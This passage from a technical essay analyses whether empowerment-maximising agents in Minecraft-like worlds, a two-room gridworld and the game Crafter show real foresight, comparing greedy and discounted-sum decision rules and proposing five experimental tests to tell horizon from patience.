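Salge and colleagues explain the behaviour differently. They stress that the agent "does not look 15 steps ahead to find places with high empowerment". It only moves to the best state one step away. They suggest that each step towards the bridge raises its empowerment, because holding a block gives it more options and so does placing the block over the lava. Nobody gave the agent the goal of reaching the far side, though it may seem to an observer to have that goal. In a short precursor, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge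 and Polani (2013) had already called the same rule "gradient ascent". In that paper's experiment, an agent built stairs in about 100 steps, while one acting at random left the ground nearly unchanged.

The hill-climbing account follows from the rule, but there is little evidence that the score rises at every step. Salge and colleagues plot the scores turn by turn for their other two experiments, but not for the bridge one.

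Both readings can be true because they describe different parts of the program. The score covers 15 steps, while the rule that uses it compares states one step away. A discounted-sum agent is also a kind of hill-climber, since in a noiseless world where it can stand still, its value V never falls along its chosen route. But V already accounts for the journey to better states, so it can rise while empowerment falls. A greedy agent follows empowerment itself and, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, may stay idle when a much better state is only a few steps away.

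Random sampling complicates this account because errors in the estimates can carry a greedy agent across a small dip in empowerment. Salge and colleagues count this as an advantage. Sampling also shortens the measure's effective reach, since it can miss positions that random sequences rarely end in. If a random sequence ends in a given position with probability p, at least one of 1,000 sequences ends there with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 63% for p = 1/1,000 but about 10% for p = 1/10,000.

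Positions across the lava are hard to find when the agent has no block, because a random sequence has to pick one up, put it in the right place and walk across. Once the agent has a block, more of the sequences should succeed. Its estimated empowerment may therefore rise when it picks up a block, even if an exact 15-step count would barely change. Some of the increase in estimated empowerment that leads the agent to the bridge could come from the program's sampling.

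The calculation can therefore reach less far ahead than its stated horizon. In the 2018 test with an existing bridge, for example, random sampling nearly always missed the way across. Salge and colleagues limited the agents in that test to 10,000 applications of the world's rules per decision. The agents that built bridges in 2014 used about 180,000 (1,000 sequences of 15 steps from each of 12 states), which may be why random sampling was good enough for them.

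*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes an older hypothesis that greedily maximising empowerment would lead agents to "interesting" states. The bridge experiment supports this hypothesis, since a one-step rule was enough to get the agent to the larger area. But Salge and colleagues used only one horizon and one rule, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the result.

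### Losses that don't show patience

In another of the 2014 experiments, lava gradually spreads over the surface of a small world. No agent died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island, some dug a cave and sealed it from above, and others stopped the lava with dams and trenches. In the cave example, the agent's empowerment became very low just after it dropped into the hole, then recovered as it dug tunnels, which might seem to show patience.

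Every available action had a low estimated score at that moment, and the agent always took the one with the highest score. It therefore couldn't accept lower empowerment now to gain more later. A fall in empowerment is evidence of looking ahead only if the agent could have avoided it, for example by standing still.

An agent can avoid an irreversible loss without being patient. In a world with five layers of earth, Salge and colleagues tested an agent that couldn't climb. It usually stayed on the surface, because it could never have climbed back out of a hole. Its score still included the positions it could reach by digging, so it could use some of the options it kept only by giving up others. They mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return.

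### Two rooms joined by a corridor

The following test separates the three kinds of foresight. It is a new calculation, not a published experiment. The 3 × 3 room from the earlier examples has a four-cell corridor leading from the middle of one side. The corridor now continues into the middle of one side of a 7 × 7 room. The agent starts in the centre of the small room, has the usual five actions and senses its position. There is no noise. The table shows how many cells the agent can reach from each point along the route.

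| Horizon n | Small room's centre | Small room's doorway | Corridor cells 1 to 4 | Large room's doorway | Next cell in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 7, 5, 5, 7 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 11, 9, 9, 13 | 19 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 14, 15, 17, 21 | 27 | 33 |

Even with the large room added, a greedy agent still stays in the centre at n = 2 and stops at the doorway at n = 3. At n = 4, the count rises at every step, so the agent walks through the corridor to the centre of the large room.

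A discounted-sum agent can cross at n = 2, even though the counts fall on the way. Compared with staying, it gives up 3.2 bits in total over the first five moves. It then gains 0.14 bits at the large room's doorway and 0.38 bits on every later step. Without discounting, it would break even on the fifteenth step. With discounting, it crosses at γ = 0.92 but stays at γ = 0.91.

| Horizon n | Greedy agent | Discounted-sum agent |
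|---|---|---|
| 1 | drifts between centre and doorway if it breaks ties at random | never crosses |
| 2 | stays in the centre | crosses if γ is above about 0.91 |
| 3 | stops at the doorway | crosses if γ is above about 0.67 |
| 4 | crosses | crosses at any γ above 0 |

An observer who saw only the crossing couldn't tell whether the agent had a four-step horizon and no patience, or a two-step horizon and a lot of patience. An agent with a longer horizon needs less patience, because the large room affects the scores earlier and the dip becomes shallower.

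Patience can't fully make up for a short horizon. At n = 1, an agent on open floor can reach five cells in either room, so a discounted-sum agent would gain nothing by crossing. At n = 2, it would cross just as readily to a 5 × 5 room as to the 7 × 7 room, because the counts along the route and at the destination are the same.

### Five tests of foresight

An experimenter who can change the agent's program and its world can use five tests to look for the source of the behaviour. In each test, it helps to record the empowerment of the state the agent chooses and of every state it could have chosen instead.

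1. Vary the horizon and keep the rule. If the behaviour appears only above some value of n, it depends on the reach of the measure. The greedy agent's crossing at n = 4 is an example. If the behaviour is the same at every horizon, the cause is probably something else, such as the rule, the sensor or random movement.

2. Vary the rule and keep the horizon. At n = 2, the greedy agent stays and the discounted-sum agent with γ = 0.92 crosses, so the difference comes from the rule. If both cross, as they do at n = 4, the crossing is no evidence of patience. An agent with the sequence rule is a useful control, because it wanders between the rooms at any horizon. At n = 2, about 85% of its sequences end in the large room in the long run, compared with 79% if it visited all cells equally. Finding an agent in the large room is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

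3. Place a trap just inside and then just outside the horizon. Suppose the agent has to choose between two one-way doors. One leads to a sealed corridor of five cells and the other to a sealed corridor of 20. The table shows which corridor the agent prefers.

| Horizon n | Greedy agent | Discounted-sum agent, at any γ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no preference | no preference |
| 3 or 4 | no preference | long corridor |
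| 5 or more | long corridor | long corridor |

From the first cell behind either door, the agent can reach five cells in four steps. In five steps, it can reach a sixth cell only in the long corridor. If the agent starts to prefer the long corridor at n = 5, it behaves like a greedy agent. If it already prefers the long corridor at n = 3 or 4, its rule must compare states beyond the next one. If it always chooses well, even at n = 1, it must be using information that isn't in its empowerment scores.

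4. Require a temporary loss. The agent must be able to stand still, and every route to the better place must pass through states with lower empowerment. The two rooms meet these conditions at n = 2. A crossing suggests patience, but the agent may also have crossed because of estimation errors or random actions. To check, the experimenter can replace the large room with a second 3 × 3 room. A discounted-sum agent then has nothing to gain and stays at any γ, whereas an agent that crossed by accident will sometimes still do so. Raising γ gradually provides another check, because a discounted-sum agent should switch from staying to crossing at a predictable value.

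5. Corrupt the world model. The experimenter leaves the large room in the world but removes it from the agent's model, so that the corridor appears to be a dead end. The discounted-sum agent with n = 2 and γ = 0.92 then stays in the centre, because the large room was its only reason to leave. The greedy agent with n = 4 still makes the same first move, since the doorway has 13 reachable cells and the centre has 12 with or without the large room. It gets no farther than the first corridor cell.

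In the fifth test, the two agents take the same route from the centre to the large room for different reasons. The discounted-sum agent sets out because of the large room. The greedy agent sets out because the doorway gives access to more of the corridor, and the large room doesn't affect its choice until it is standing in the doorway.

If corrupting part of the agent's model doesn't change its behavior, the agent isn't using that part to choose its actions. It may have learned a habit, or it may be moving at random. Some trained agents don't use an explicit model when they act, so the experimenter has to change the world after training instead. An agent that keeps walking to a room that is no longer there may have learned the route from its long-run benefits, but it isn't recalculating those benefits as it walks.

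The 2014 bridge experiment needs the same tests. With a shorter horizon, the agents might stop building. With the same horizon and a corridor that first lowers empowerment, they should stop unless sampling errors happen to move them through it. Removing the far side from the model would show whether the agents pick up the first block because of what lies across the lava or because blocks are useful for climbing.

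### The house in Crafter

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues used the discounted-sum rule in a much larger world, the survival game Crafter. The agent has 17 actions and sees only part of the world. Only its inventory counts towards its empowerment.

The climbing policy, which seeks high estimated empowerment, controls the agent for the first 100 steps of each episode, and a random skill then controls it for up to 900 more. In one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword under the climbing policy. From that state, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a tree or defeat an enemy.

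The agents completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training, without any reward from the game. According to Ji and colleagues, the best earlier result for agents exploring without outside rewards was about 5.5 achievements, with the same amount of training.

The houses that agents built at night appeared early in training and were made of plants and crafting tables. The main example comes from one training run, and the paper also shows selected pictures of placed blocks from the other four.

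Ji and colleagues list building houses among the skills the agent carries out after the climbing phase. A skill is rewarded for being recognisable, here from changes in the inventory, and not for reaching states with high empowerment. A shelter that protects the agent until morning would otherwise be a good example of giving something up for later options. Placing a plant uses up a sapling and building a table uses up wood, so a skill might leave plants and tables around the agent simply because using up those materials makes it easy to recognise.

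This explanation is untested but would be easy to check. An experimenter could keep the materials the same and count how often agents build houses with and without enemies. If they built just as often without enemies, protection would be a poor explanation. Building mainly when enemies were near would strengthen the case for protection, though the experiment wouldn't show how far ahead the agent looks.

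The Crafter results don't pass any of the five tests, mostly because Ji and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether empowerment could work in large worlds. They didn't vary the reach of the measure separately from the reach of the rule. In Crafter, both have a discount of 0.95, which reduces the weight of a gain 100 steps away to 0.6%. The gridworld experiments in *The Geometry of Empowerment* have the same limitation. Ji and colleagues set both discounts to 0.95 in the open grid and 0.99 in the world with the key, so we can't tell from the agent's trip to fetch the key which discount mattered.

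In the comparison of climbing and skill policies, estimated empowerment rises while the climbing policy acts and falls once a skill takes over. This supports the distinction between being in control and exerting control, but it does not test the rule either. To test for patience, Ji and colleagues would also have needed a greedy climbing policy that used the same estimates.

Building a table uses up wood before the agent can make tools, but it doesn't necessarily reduce empowerment, even temporarily. An agent beside a table with some of its wood gone may already have more useful skills than one with all its wood and no table. Ji and colleagues report that estimated empowerment rises over the climbing phase, so a policy that sought only immediate gains in empowerment might have taken much the same route.

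The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, but Ji and colleagues didn't vary how far away a danger was. They also trained an agent rewarded only for staying alive, which learned to survive but not to craft complex items, so the empowered agents' crafting isn't just a by-product of survival. We can learn little about the agent's foresight from this comparison, because it changes what the agent is rewarded for.

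The number of achievements isn't a reliable sign of empowerment either. One variant in the same study averaged more than nine achievements, although its training reward no longer gave a valid estimate of empowerment. In another variant, achievements stayed high while estimated empowerment collapsed.

The agents choose their actions with trained networks and don't simulate the game's rules first, so the fifth test would require changing Crafter after training. For example, tables could no longer let the agent make tools. An agent that kept building tables would be following a habit, at least until it had time to learn the new rule.

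The most useful next experiment would give the measure and the climbing policy separate discounts. The measure could keep its discount of 0.95 while the climbing policy considered only the next state. If the agents still gathered wood and built tables, the estimates of what their skills could achieve would be enough to explain that behaviour. If they stopped, the behaviour would depend on the climbing policy looking further ahead, and recording empowerment along the way would show whether the agents also needed patience.
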